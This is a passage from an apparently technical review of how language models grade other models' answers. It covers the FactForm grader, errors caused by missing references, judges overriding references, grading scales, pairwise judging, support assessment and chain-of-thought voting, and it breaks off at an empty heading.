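For the main test, the researchers drew 998 new answers from EVOUNA, the set of answers from five 2023 systems described earlier. Half had been marked correct against the references and half incorrect. The researchers fixed the method, the analysis and the criteria for success in advance, and sealed every score before anyone labelled an answer. People then judged whether 400 of the answers were factually true. These were all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with an LLM judge and a random sample of the rest. The researchers weighted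 the results to represent all 998.

About 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in EVOUNA turned out to be true, so a grader that reproduced its labels perfectly would still reject many true answers.

The table covers 384 answers, leaving out 16 that did not really answer the question or whose correctness people could not settle. The lenient error is the average score given to wrong answers, and the strict error is 1 minus the average score given to correct answers. For a yes/no grader, these are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The last column, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

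| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
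| LLM judge, yes/no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

FactForm's balanced error was 0.035 lower (95% interval 0.019 to 0.050) than that of the yes/no judge, the best of the other graders. FactForm met all the criteria set in advance. It improved on the yes/no judge by rejecting fewer correct answers. But it accepted wrong answers more often than the yes/no judge did, so someone who cares mainly about false acceptances would still choose the yes/no judge.

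Without the retrieved note, FactForm's balanced error rose only to 0.087, still lower than every other grader's. Most of the gain therefore came from the form, which lets the judge use its own knowledge to accept an answer that doesn't match the references. This approach suits trivia about famous people and places, because a current model can supply most of the facts without retrieval. The note would probably matter more on obscure subjects, although Wikipedia may also cover them less thoroughly.

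Adding the note to the yes/no judge's ordinary prompt lowered its balanced error from 0.112 to 0.095. This is about half the improvement FactForm gave, and it takes much less work.

FactForm also made mistakes. When asked which number on the Beaufort scale is a gale, one system answered 9, while the references gave 8. FactForm accepted the 9 because the note loosely described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9. It also rejected "New Zealand Cricket" as the team nicknamed the Black Caps, reasoning too literally that this is the name of the sport's governing body and not the national team.

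### How far to trust the result

The sample favours FactForm. Half of its answers are labelled incorrect in EVOUNA, and about 22% of its correct answers were missing from the references. That share would be nearer 10% on the full Natural Questions sets, where people accepted about three-quarters of answers. FactForm's advantage comes from the correct answers missing from the references, so it would probably be smaller on an ordinary set. Among the answers labelled correct in EVOUNA, the yes/no judge did better, with a balanced error of 0.192 compared with FactForm's 0.244, although very few of those answers were wrong.

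FactForm's advantage also depended on the judge model. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek, the ordinary judges declined to score many answers. On the 285 labelled answers that all four LLM graders scored, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 and the others' was 0.050 to 0.051, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison doesn't reproduce FactForm's improvement, but it doesn't show that FactForm is worse with Terra either, because these were mostly the easier answers. FactForm's scores changed more between the two models than the ordinary judges' did, mainly because of large disagreements on about 4% of answers.

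The researchers were testing their own method on the same kinds of question they had used to develop it. Freezing the method and sealing the scores guarded against tuning it to the test, but the researchers could still have chosen a test that suited it. The human raters were volunteers, drawn from colleagues and acquaintances. They agreed well on the random sample (kappa 0.85) but only moderately on the disputed answers (0.50), which strongly affect the comparison. FactForm kept its lead whichever rater's judgement was used to settle all the disagreements. All the questions were short, factual and in English. FactForm cost about a third of a cent per answer for two runs, roughly four times as much as an ordinary judge.

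### How reference gaps can change a decision

Feng and colleagues built FactForm after finding that missing references could lead researchers to choose the wrong rule for adjusting a model's confidence. A model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, and many systems give the answer only if this confidence is high enough. Because models are often overconfident, developers adjust the stated confidence with a rule fitted to graded answers. For example, Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down.

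Developers can choose between rules with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Write *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ for the confidence that two rules give an answer, *Y* for the human verdict and *s* for the grader's score. On one answer, the difference between the rules' Brier scores is

(*p*ₐ − *s*)² − (*p*ᵦ − *s*)² = *p*ₐ² − *p*ᵦ² − 2*s*(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)

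Replacing *s* with *Y* gives the difference under human grading. Subtracting one from the other removes the squared terms, and averaging over *n* answers leaves

(difference under the grader) − (difference under people) = −(2/*n*) Σ (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)(*s* − *Y*)

A grading error therefore matters in proportion to how far the two rules disagree about that answer. It has no effect where they agree.

In one case from the study, a model was 100% confident in a correct answer, and isotonic regression lowered this to 72%. Exact match marked the answer wrong. Under the human verdict, the original confidence has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the adjusted one scores 0.28² = 0.078. Under exact match, the original scores 1 and the adjusted one 0.72² = 0.518. The exact-match error therefore shifts the difference between the two scores by 0.56 in favour of the adjusted confidence, as the formula predicts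 (−2 × (0.72 − 1) × (0 − 1) = −0.56).

One such error would make little difference to an average. But exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, so nearly all its errors are in the same direction, towards lower confidence.

The pilot study tested whether this could change the choice of rule. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a small Qwen model answered 300 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The researchers used exact match both to fit the rules and to choose the best one for each model and dataset, then compared the chosen rules with the models' original confidence on new answers. People could judge 141 of these new answers correct or incorrect. These are the same 141 answers on which exact match was far too strict in the comparison with containment.

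| Test | Answers | Chosen rules compared with original confidence, under exact match | Under human verdicts | 95% interval for the human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 141 | 0.239 better | 0.103 worse | 0.033 to 0.166 worse |
| New questions | 144 | 0.121 better | 0.017 worse | 0.031 better to 0.060 worse |

In the pilot, the chosen rules would have made a system much too cautious. If it gave only answers with at least 80% confidence, it would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than with the original confidence, but only 8 more wrong ones.

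The effect was much smaller on new questions, and the interval includes zero unless the 32 replies in which the model declined to answer count as failures. The formula is exact, so reference gaps can certainly distort such a choice. It is much less certain how often they do so in practice, since the evidence is one small pilot and a weak replication.

There is also little evidence yet that FactForm would lead to better choices. It picked the best rule in both of these tests, but its designers had used those answers to develop it. On the fresh EVOUNA answers, it picked the same rule as six of the eight other graders, and that rule was very slightly worse than the best one.

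### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge that uses its own knowledge can accept a true answer that the reference omits, such as Columbus, but it can also reject an answer that matches a good reference. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 did something similar.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts on purpose. They replaced the reference for each question with a wrong one and wrote two one-sentence answers, one matching the original reference and the other matching the replacement. A judge that follows the reference should accept whichever answer matches the reference it is given. Some replacements came at random from other questions with the same type of answer, so a little-known name might become the reference for a question about a famous goalkeeper. Others were plausible, such as a different goalkeeper.

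The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost when the researchers swapped the reference. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions, random | Natural Questions, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
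| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the new reference. On SciQ, Llama's accuracy fell to 36%, which is worse than guessing. To score that low, even if it rejected every matching answer, it must also have used its own knowledge to accept at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

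Two further results support this explanation. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer that the judge itself believed, and it was smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs. With random replacements, a firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on Natural Questions from 37 points to 22.5.

Lee and colleagues describe the weakness as general and find that larger models are not reliably better. In their table, however, some newer models do much better. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost far less than the ordinary one. The random replacements are an extreme test, since few real datasets contain reference answers unrelated to the question. Plausible errors are more common in practice, and they caused much smaller losses. The risk is therefore greatest with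 older or cheaper judges, and on well-known facts.

### When to follow the reference strictly

A judge should compare answers strictly with the reference when the reference defines what counts as correct. If a question asks what a supplied document states, an answer that contradicts the document is wrong even if it is factually true. A company testing whether an assistant knows its refund policy wants the policy in the reference, not the usual one in the industry. Some researchers give models false statements to see whether the models will reason from them, and a judge that graded by the real facts would ruin the test.

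It is also the better standard when the reference is more reliable than the judge, as with expert-written answers to difficult questions, like those in the business and finance set, or questions about events after the judge's training. The same standard is better for comparing a new score with older ones based on the same references, because a judge that overrides some incorrect references would give the new model an unfair advantage.

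Following the references makes less sense when the aim is to estimate how often a model's answers are true and the references are old or incomplete, as in Natural Questions. The judge then needs some way to accept an answer like Columbus even though it doesn't match the reference. FactForm's order is reasonable because it doesn't let the judge's beliefs cancel a match with the reference, although a false statement about the thing asked still lowers the score.

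Correcting the references may be better still, because it fixes the problem for every later model and grader. Disagreements between a strict judge and a more permissive one can help find the answers worth checking. In the main FactForm test, 8.5% of the answers were accepted by FactForm but rejected by the yes/no judge, and the reverse was true for 1.0%. Someone who reviewed only these would have looked up about 95 answers instead of 998, and could have added "Columbus" to the list.

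## Long answers and graded scales

A one-word answer is usually right or wrong, but a longer answer can be partly right. It may make ten claims, get nine right and leave out the fact the user needed. A rater has to decide which claims matter, how serious each error is and how much an answer may omit, and careful raters can disagree.

The number of claims alone can make an answer harder to grade. Suppose a judge assesses each claim correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, and passes an answer only if it judges every claim to be right. It would pass a fully correct answer with ten claims only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Real judges probably don't follow this model exactly, but GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 40% on the longest EVOUNA answers.

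Human graders also agree less with each other when they mark long answers on a graded scale. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average, and only 42% of marks were within one point of the average for that exam.

### Four kinds of verdict

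| Format | What the judge returns | Main weakness with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether the answer passes | One omission can decide the verdict |
| Score, such as 1 to 5 | An overall mark | Raters draw the lines between marks in different places |
| Choice | The better of two answers | Both answers may be wrong, or equally good |
| Item by item | A verdict on each claim or criterion | Someone has to choose the items and their weights |

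Agreement with human raters tends to fall as the number of labels grows. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short science answers. With two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", the model matched the human label on 76% of answers (kappa 0.51). With five labels, including "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", it matched on 57% (kappa 0.34). Its most common error was confusing correct and partially correct answers, so partial credit is difficult to grade even when answers are short.

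Running the judge several times didn't help much. Deng and colleagues ran it ten times on each answer and withheld the grade if too few runs agreed. With five labels, a stricter agreement threshold cut the share of answers graded from 93% to 54% but raised accuracy only from 59% to 64%. These figures imply that the judge was right on about 53% of the answers removed, so disagreement between runs was a weak sign of error.

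The range of a numerical scale also matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which for a single rater is

ICC = *V*(items) / (*V*(items) + *V*(raters) + *V*(residual))

Here *V*(items) is the variance from real differences between items, *V*(raters) is the variance from some raters being harsher than others, and *V*(residual) is the rest. Unlike a Pearson correlation, the ICC falls if one rater is consistently harsher.

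The models' average scores agreed best with the students' on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the number of available steps doesn't explain the difference. The best scale also varied by benchmark, so 0–5 is a reasonable default but isn't always the best choice. On open-ended tasks, a model's scores were less consistent across scales, so a researcher can't safely compare a 7 out of 10 in one paper with a 3.5 out of 5 in another.

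### Scoring an answer or choosing between two

A judge that picks the better of two answers doesn't have to decide what score each one deserves. In *Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems*, Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues compared this format with scoring on a scale at a consulting company, using 50 questions from its consultants. Two systems, one built on GPT-4o-mini and the other on Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered from the company's documents. Prometheus 2, a model fine-tuned for grading, judged the answers.

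| | Experts | Prometheus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, GPT-4o-mini | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Average score, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Share of pairs in which Gemini won | 75% | 60% |

On the 1–5 scale, the correlation and kappa between the judge's scores and the experts' were both only 0.25. The judge gave the same score as the expert on 66.7% of answers, but it missed the one-point gap between the systems and scored the weaker one slightly higher. When it chose between answers, it agreed with the experts 80% of the time.

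The 80% agreement with the experts is only five percentage points above what a program would have achieved by always choosing Gemini. Assuming there were no ties, the kappa for the choices was about 0.56, which is still better than 0.25. Only one expert assessed each item, so nobody knows how well two experts would have agreed on either task.

Direct comparison also magnifies differences that shouldn't count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and rewrote the one the judge had rated lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when it scored the answers separately. In another test, the judge assessed only formatting, and both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well. Separate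 scores were identical for 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, while direct comparison produced a tie for only 2% to 7%.

In the formatting test, separate scoring usually gave the correct result, a tie. But it isn't necessarily more accurate in general, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would never change its preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a related problem with two small OpenAI models. When they scored two sets of answers separately, the average gap was 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10, but many of their choices between answers with nearly equal scores changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

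Comparisons also take more work. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that a judge's choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so a full ranking may require comparing every pair. For ten answers, that means 45 comparisons instead of ten scores, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Pairwise comparison is therefore best suited to deciding between two systems, and it can't show what share of a system's answers are correct.

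### Two tests for 54 judges

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers. The questions drew on sources such as Wikipedia passages, technical support pages and company documents. The models that answered them saw retrieved passages, the correct passages or no passages. Three annotators compared each answer with a reference and gave it 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to or contradicted the reference. Each judge graded every answer twice, with the order of the answer and reference swapped the second time, and a program averaged the two scores.

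The first test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 judges passed. The second used kappa. The researchers averaged each judge's kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801:

*z* = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

A judge reached the top tier if its *z* was above −1, and 27 did.

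A judge can pass the first test and fail the second because a high correlation doesn't require identical scores. Suppose people give 60 answers full credit, 20 half credit and 20 none. A judge gives full credit to the 20 half-credit answers and agrees with people on the rest. Its correlation with people is 0.875, well above the cutoff, but it gives the right score on only 80% of answers, and its kappa is 0.58.

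In practice, the second test had mostly the same effect as a higher correlation cutoff. The nine judges it removed had the lowest correlations of the 36, from 0.800 to 0.823. One of them, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728. A correlation cutoff of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges. The argument against relying on correlation is sound, but these results provide little evidence that a judge can correlate highly with human raters and still give badly calibrated scores.

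Only five of the 27 judges that passed exceeded the human kappa of 0.801, and the lowest had a kappa of 0.753. Passing means that a judge's agreement was close to human level by a fairly generous standard.

Han and colleagues call four of the judges "super-consistent" because they agreed with the annotators noticeably more than the annotators agreed with one another. They suggest that such a judge may be more reliable than a person, or may be missing legitimate differences of opinion. A simpler explanation is that some of the annotators' disagreement is just error, in which case a good judge should agree with them more than they agree with one another. If two people each depart independently from the consensus on 10% of yes/no verdicts, they will agree with each other 82% of the time. A judge that always gave the consensus verdict would agree with each of them 90% of the time.

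### Checking whether sources support an answer

Another way to grade a long answer is to check each sentence against the source it cites. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on this task in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC is a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), systems had to answer broad questions in several sentences and cite a passage for each sentence.

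The assessors and GPT-4o labelled each sentence as having full, partial or no support from the first passage it cited. On 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch and labelled 6,742 sentences, with these results:

| | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: no support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Assessor: full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

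GPT-4o and the assessor agreed on 56% of sentences, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more generous than the assessor on 31% of sentences and stricter on 13%. Most disagreements involved the middle label, partial support. For example, an answer about Taylor Swift's relationships said she had become less naive and more discerning. The cited article quoted a source calling her "way less naive" after a break-up. GPT-4o labelled this partial support and the assessor labelled it no support, and either label seems defensible.

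On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72.1%, with a kappa of about 0.57, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate on these topics. Cases where GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose none fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, while cases where GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose none stayed at about 6%. The assessors seem to have corrected clear mistakes and left many borderline labels alone. The topics were also different, which may explain some of the change. Researchers who want an independent check on a judge should hide its verdicts from the raters.

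The disagreements had less effect on how systems ranked. With full support worth 1 and partial support worth half, GPT-4o's labels averaged 0.64 and the assessors' 0.53. But the two sets of labels gave similar rankings of the 45 submissions, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88 to 0.89 on the topics labelled from scratch. For submissions' scores on individual topics, τ was only 0.47 to 0.54. As with string matching, the leniency was roughly constant, so the order stayed mostly the same, and averaging over topics removed much of the noise.

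Human assessors made some of the errors. A new assessor labelled 537 of the disputed sentences without seeing the earlier labels. On the topics labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the disputed sentences and with the original assessor on 31%. If the new labels were right, and so were the labels on which GPT-4o and the original assessors agreed, GPT-4o would have been correct on about 78% of all sentences and the original assessors on about 70%. One person's labels aren't enough to establish which was more accurate, but the researchers found cases in which assessors had missed support in the middle of a passage or relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing or overlooking the end of a sentence.

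Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 405B on the disputed sentences. It agreed with GPT-4o much more (kappa 0.60 on the topics labelled from scratch) than the new assessor did (0.29). Both models gave about half of these sentences the "partial support" label.

### Legal questions

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as a yes/no judge of answers to questions that people had sent to South Korea's fire agency. One question was whether an open corridor counts towards a building's floor area when deciding if a floor is legally "windowless". The judge compared each answer with the agency's official reply and passed it if it was factually correct and sufficiently complete. Two of the researchers also graded the answers, with access to the relevant statutes, and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.88.

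The judge agreed with the human verdicts on 88.3% of answers, a kappa of about 0.74. It rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8% of all answers) and accepted 3% of the wrong ones (0.9% of all answers), so its score for the system was about 10 points too low.

Many false rejections occurred when the official reply was brief and the answer gave more detail. The InstructGPT judge on Natural Questions made the opposite error, accepting long answers with invented details. Both errors arise because a short reference can't show whether additional detail is true, so a judge given only the reference must either accept the detail or penalise it. Giving the judge the relevant statute would probably help more than changing how strict it is.

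German law exams are much harder to grade. Students write a full solution to a case, and the argument counts for more than the result. Nagl and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, a reference solution and a 100-point marking scheme with ten criteria. Reaching the right result earns up to 20 points, applying the law to the facts up to 15, and correct citation and similar formalities up to 2. Under the scheme, the judge should give credit for defensible alternatives and not penalise the same mistake twice.

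Three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. Thirty came from people, half of whom could use an LLM, and 15 came from models.

| Comparison with the reviewers' average | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, correctness of the result | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Correlation, total score | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Average difference in total score, in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
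| Kappa, pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The decline on model-written solutions is consistent but uncertain. With 15 solutions, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0.16 to 0.86, so the drop from 0.76 could easily be chance. Greater disagreement among human reviewers doesn't explain the drop, because the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer was 0.69 on model-written solutions, close to the 0.71 on solutions that people wrote without an LLM.

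Nagl and colleagues found stronger evidence that authorship matters when they had five more models grade the same solutions. Relative to the reviewers, all five were more generous to model-written solutions than to human-written ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written solutions 7 points too high and model-written ones 18 points too high, so using it to compare students with models would favour the models by about 11 points. The judges may be more generous to models because models write fluent, well-organised solutions even when they apply the wrong law or barely discuss the facts.

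The highest and lowest reviewer scores for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. If reviewers' scores vary roughly normally, another reviewer of the same kind would differ from the average of the three by about 13 points. GPT-5.4-mini differed from that average by 10.8 points on human-written solutions and 13.1 on model-written ones, so by this rough measure it did about as well as another person would have. It did less well in a formal test of whether it could replace a reviewer, succeeding against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions and none on model-written ones. But each reviewer had graded at most 21 of the solutions used in either case, which is too few for a firm answer.

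METEOR, a conventional metric, also did surprisingly well, correlating at about 0.72 with the reviewers' average over all 45 solutions. It counts the words an answer shares with a reference, including synonyms and words that differ only in their endings. German exam solutions follow a fixed structure and cite the same statutes, so a good one shares much of its wording with the reference. The metric can't show which part of an argument failed, and a student who knew about it could easily exploit it.

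### Where people disagree as well

Judges can usually determine whether a long answer's conclusion matches a clear reference, as in the fire-safety questions. They can also rank systems over many answers, even when the scores they give are too high or too low. In the German study, replacing GPT-5.4-mini with any of the other five judges left the ranking of 12 systems almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97.

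Graders agree much less about partial credit. Reducing the TREC labels to "full support" and "anything less" raises agreement on the topics labelled from scratch from 56% to 74%, and kappa from 0.33 to 0.47, so the middle label explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. A three-way scale is worth using only if the difference between partial and full credit will affect a decision.

A clearer rule can resolve some disputes over partial credit. An evaluator can specify how many of a person's professions an answer must name, or whether true but unrequested detail is acceptable, and give human raters and the model judge the same instruction. A rule is less likely to settle how deeply a legal argument should discuss a difficult point, because experienced examiners have different standards. On such questions, a model judge that disagrees with one examiner may agree with another.

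For this reason, validating a judge of long answers requires at least two human experts to score each answer independently, preferably on each criterion. If the experts agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge needs fixing. If the experts' own scores are far apart, reporting the range is more honest than treating the average as the correct mark.

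## Asking the judge to reason before its verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. A judge that replies only "Yes" or "No" must make the whole comparison in one step. If it writes some reasoning first (chain-of-thought), the verdict also depends on that reasoning. For example, the judge could extract the direct answer (Tulsa, Oklahoma) from Bing Chat's reply about *The Outsiders*, state that it matches the reference and accept it. The extra sentence about the neighbourhood would be less likely to affect the verdict.

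A judge's explanation can affect its verdict only if it comes first. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) took a popular judge prompt that asked for scores before an explanation and reversed the order. They compared the verdicts from both versions with the majority view of three people on 80 pairs of answers. With the explanation first, GPT-4's agreement rose from 52.7% to 56.5%, and ChatGPT's rose from 44.4% to 52.6%. GPT-4's gain amounts to only three pairs, so ChatGPT's is more convincing.

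Even when the reasoning comes first, it may not determine the verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a model's final answer can often be read from its internal activations before it writes any reasoning. When researchers altered those activations to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to support that answer. A judge could rationalise a verdict in the same way. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a prompt meant to prevent this. The judge first collects notes and quotations for each criterion, then scores the candidates using only those notes, which it can no longer edit.

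A prompt can ask any model to think step by step. Reasoning models do so by default because their developers trained them to write long reasoning before answering, mostly on problems with checkable solutions. This training helps them judge answers only if the skill of solving problems transfers to judging. Some researchers train judges directly. *Generative Verifiers* (2024), for example, trains models to check a solution step by step before deciding whether it is correct.

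### Five prompts on the same answers

In the EVOUNA study, Wang and colleagues tried four variations on their original yes/no prompt, all with GPT-3.5 as the judge. One told the judge to consider only the answer itself and ignore background information. Another asked for a verdict followed by a reason. The chain-of-thought prompt asked the judge to think step by step before giving its verdict, and the last added four graded examples. The table shows the percentage of answers to Natural Questions on which the judge agreed with the human labels.

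| Prompt | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 69.5 |
| Ignore background | 93.9 | 82.9 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 65.7 |
| Verdict, then reason | 89.6 | 76.2 | 73.3 | 64.3 | 55.6 |
| Chain-of-thought, then verdict | 90.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 80.4 |
| Four graded examples | 93.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 75.3 |

Chain-of-thought raised agreement by 11 points on Bing Chat's long answers and lowered it by 3 points on FiD's short ones. The published accuracy and F1 figures, combined with the human scores, make it possible to estimate which errors changed. (This F1 measures the judge's verdicts, not shared words.)

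| Prompt | Bing Chat: correct answers rejected | Bing Chat: wrong answers accepted | FiD: correct answers rejected | FiD: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Chain-of-thought, then verdict | 17% | 29% | 7% | 16% |
| Verdict, then reason | 54% | 5% | 14% | 2% |

Chain-of-thought made the judge more lenient. It halved the false rejections of Bing Chat's answers but more than doubled the false acceptances, so the balanced error stayed at about 23%. Agreement on Bing Chat's answers rose because people had accepted 80% of them, which made false rejections the more common error. The judge already rejected few of FiD's correct answers, so leniency could correct few errors there, and the extra false acceptances lowered agreement.

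The extra leniency did improve the ranking of the five systems. People ranked Bing Chat first, and the same estimates move it from last under the original prompt to about third under chain-of-thought. The rank correlation with people rises from −0.3 to about 0.7, although rounding in the published figures leaves some doubt about which system came second.

Asking for a reason after the verdict lowered agreement with human raters on all five sets of answers. The request in the prompt seems to have made the judge much stricter. The reason itself cannot have affected the verdict, because the judge wrote it afterwards. Part of the drop could also have come from the researchers' program, if it counted unclear replies as "No" when reading the longer responses.

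Chiang and Lee (2023) found that the same kind of request had the opposite effect. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, they had ChatGPT rate news summaries and chatbot replies on four qualities each, and averaged 20 ratings for each item. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human ratings.

| What ChatGPT had to write | Summaries | Chatbot replies |
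|---|---|---|
| Only a number | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| A rating, in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating picks one that is easier to explain, which tends to be closer to the human rating. This cannot fully explain the improvement, because the correlation also rose when ChatGPT could reply in any form, even though it usually still wrote only a number. The wording of the request can therefore change a verdict before the judge has written anything. An experiment that adds "think step by step" to a prompt tests both the reasoning and the new wording.

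### Sampling several chains and taking a vote

A judge may write different reasoning each time it grades the same answer, and some chains will contain mistakes. The probability that it accepts an answer is an average over all the chains *r* it might write:

P(accept) = Σ P(*r*) × P(accept | *r*)

A single run samples only one of the judge's possible chains of reasoning. In self-consistency, a researcher samples several and takes the majority verdict, so that the grade does not depend on one chain that happens to go wrong.

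If each of five independent chains reaches the right verdict with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.7, this is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84, so voting raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. For *p* = 0.4, it is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.32, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. Voting reduces random errors and makes systematic ones more likely.

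Most sets of answers contain both kinds of error. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on each of 80 ordinary answers, but only 20% of the time on each of 20 incomplete answers, because it is too lenient about partial credit. A single run gets about 76 of the 100 right. A majority vote of five runs gets about 80 right, including almost all the ordinary answers but only about one of the incomplete ones.

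In their 2024 work on open models, Kamalloo and colleagues tried to make up for the weaknesses of small judges with self-consistency, taking the majority verdict from three replies. Their main judge was Zephyr, which has 7 billion parameters. After a few examples with explanations, it wrote its own explanation and then "yes" or "no" on a new line. The researchers tested it on the same 301 questions and 12 systems as in their 2023 study, and measured how well its ranking of the systems matched the human ranking.

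| Zephyr's set-up | Spearman | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, one reply | 0.816 | 0.643 |
| Direct verdict, vote of three | 0.865 | 0.698 |
| Reasoning and examples, one reply | 0.874 | 0.739 |
| Reasoning and examples, vote of three | 0.930 | 0.812 |
| Reasoning and examples, vote of nine | 0.938 | 0.822 |

Voting and reasoning each helped, and the combination helped most. But the prompts with reasoning also contained the examples, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from reasoning. Going from three replies to nine improved the Spearman correlation only by about as much as one swap between neighbouring systems would. A stronger model was still better than a vote, since GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.958 with a single reply and no examples.

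These three replies came from beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations. Those often resemble each other, so the replies were not independent samples. Random sampling would be closer to the arithmetic above, but with three replies it gave a lower Spearman correlation, 0.898. A small model's less probable replies may contain enough extra mistakes to cancel the benefit of variety.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is who lived in Jamestown before the English arrived. The reference answer is "Uninhabited", and the answer under test is "Virginia Algonquians". In two of its three explanations, Zephyr relied on its own knowledge and accepted the answer. In the third, it followed the reference and rejected it. The prompt told the judge to use both its knowledge and the reference, so all three explanations are reasonable readings of it, and the vote was between two standards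 of correctness. A clearer instruction would settle this better than more samples.

Voting cannot remove position bias, because the error is systematic. Wang, Li and colleagues had their judges choose between two answers and averaged the scores from several explanations. With six explanations, GPT-4 agreed with people on 60.9% of pairs when the order of the answers stayed the same, and on 62.5% when each order was used three times. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These differences are small on 80 pairs, but swapping the order required no extra explanations.

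### Reasoning narrows a judge's scores

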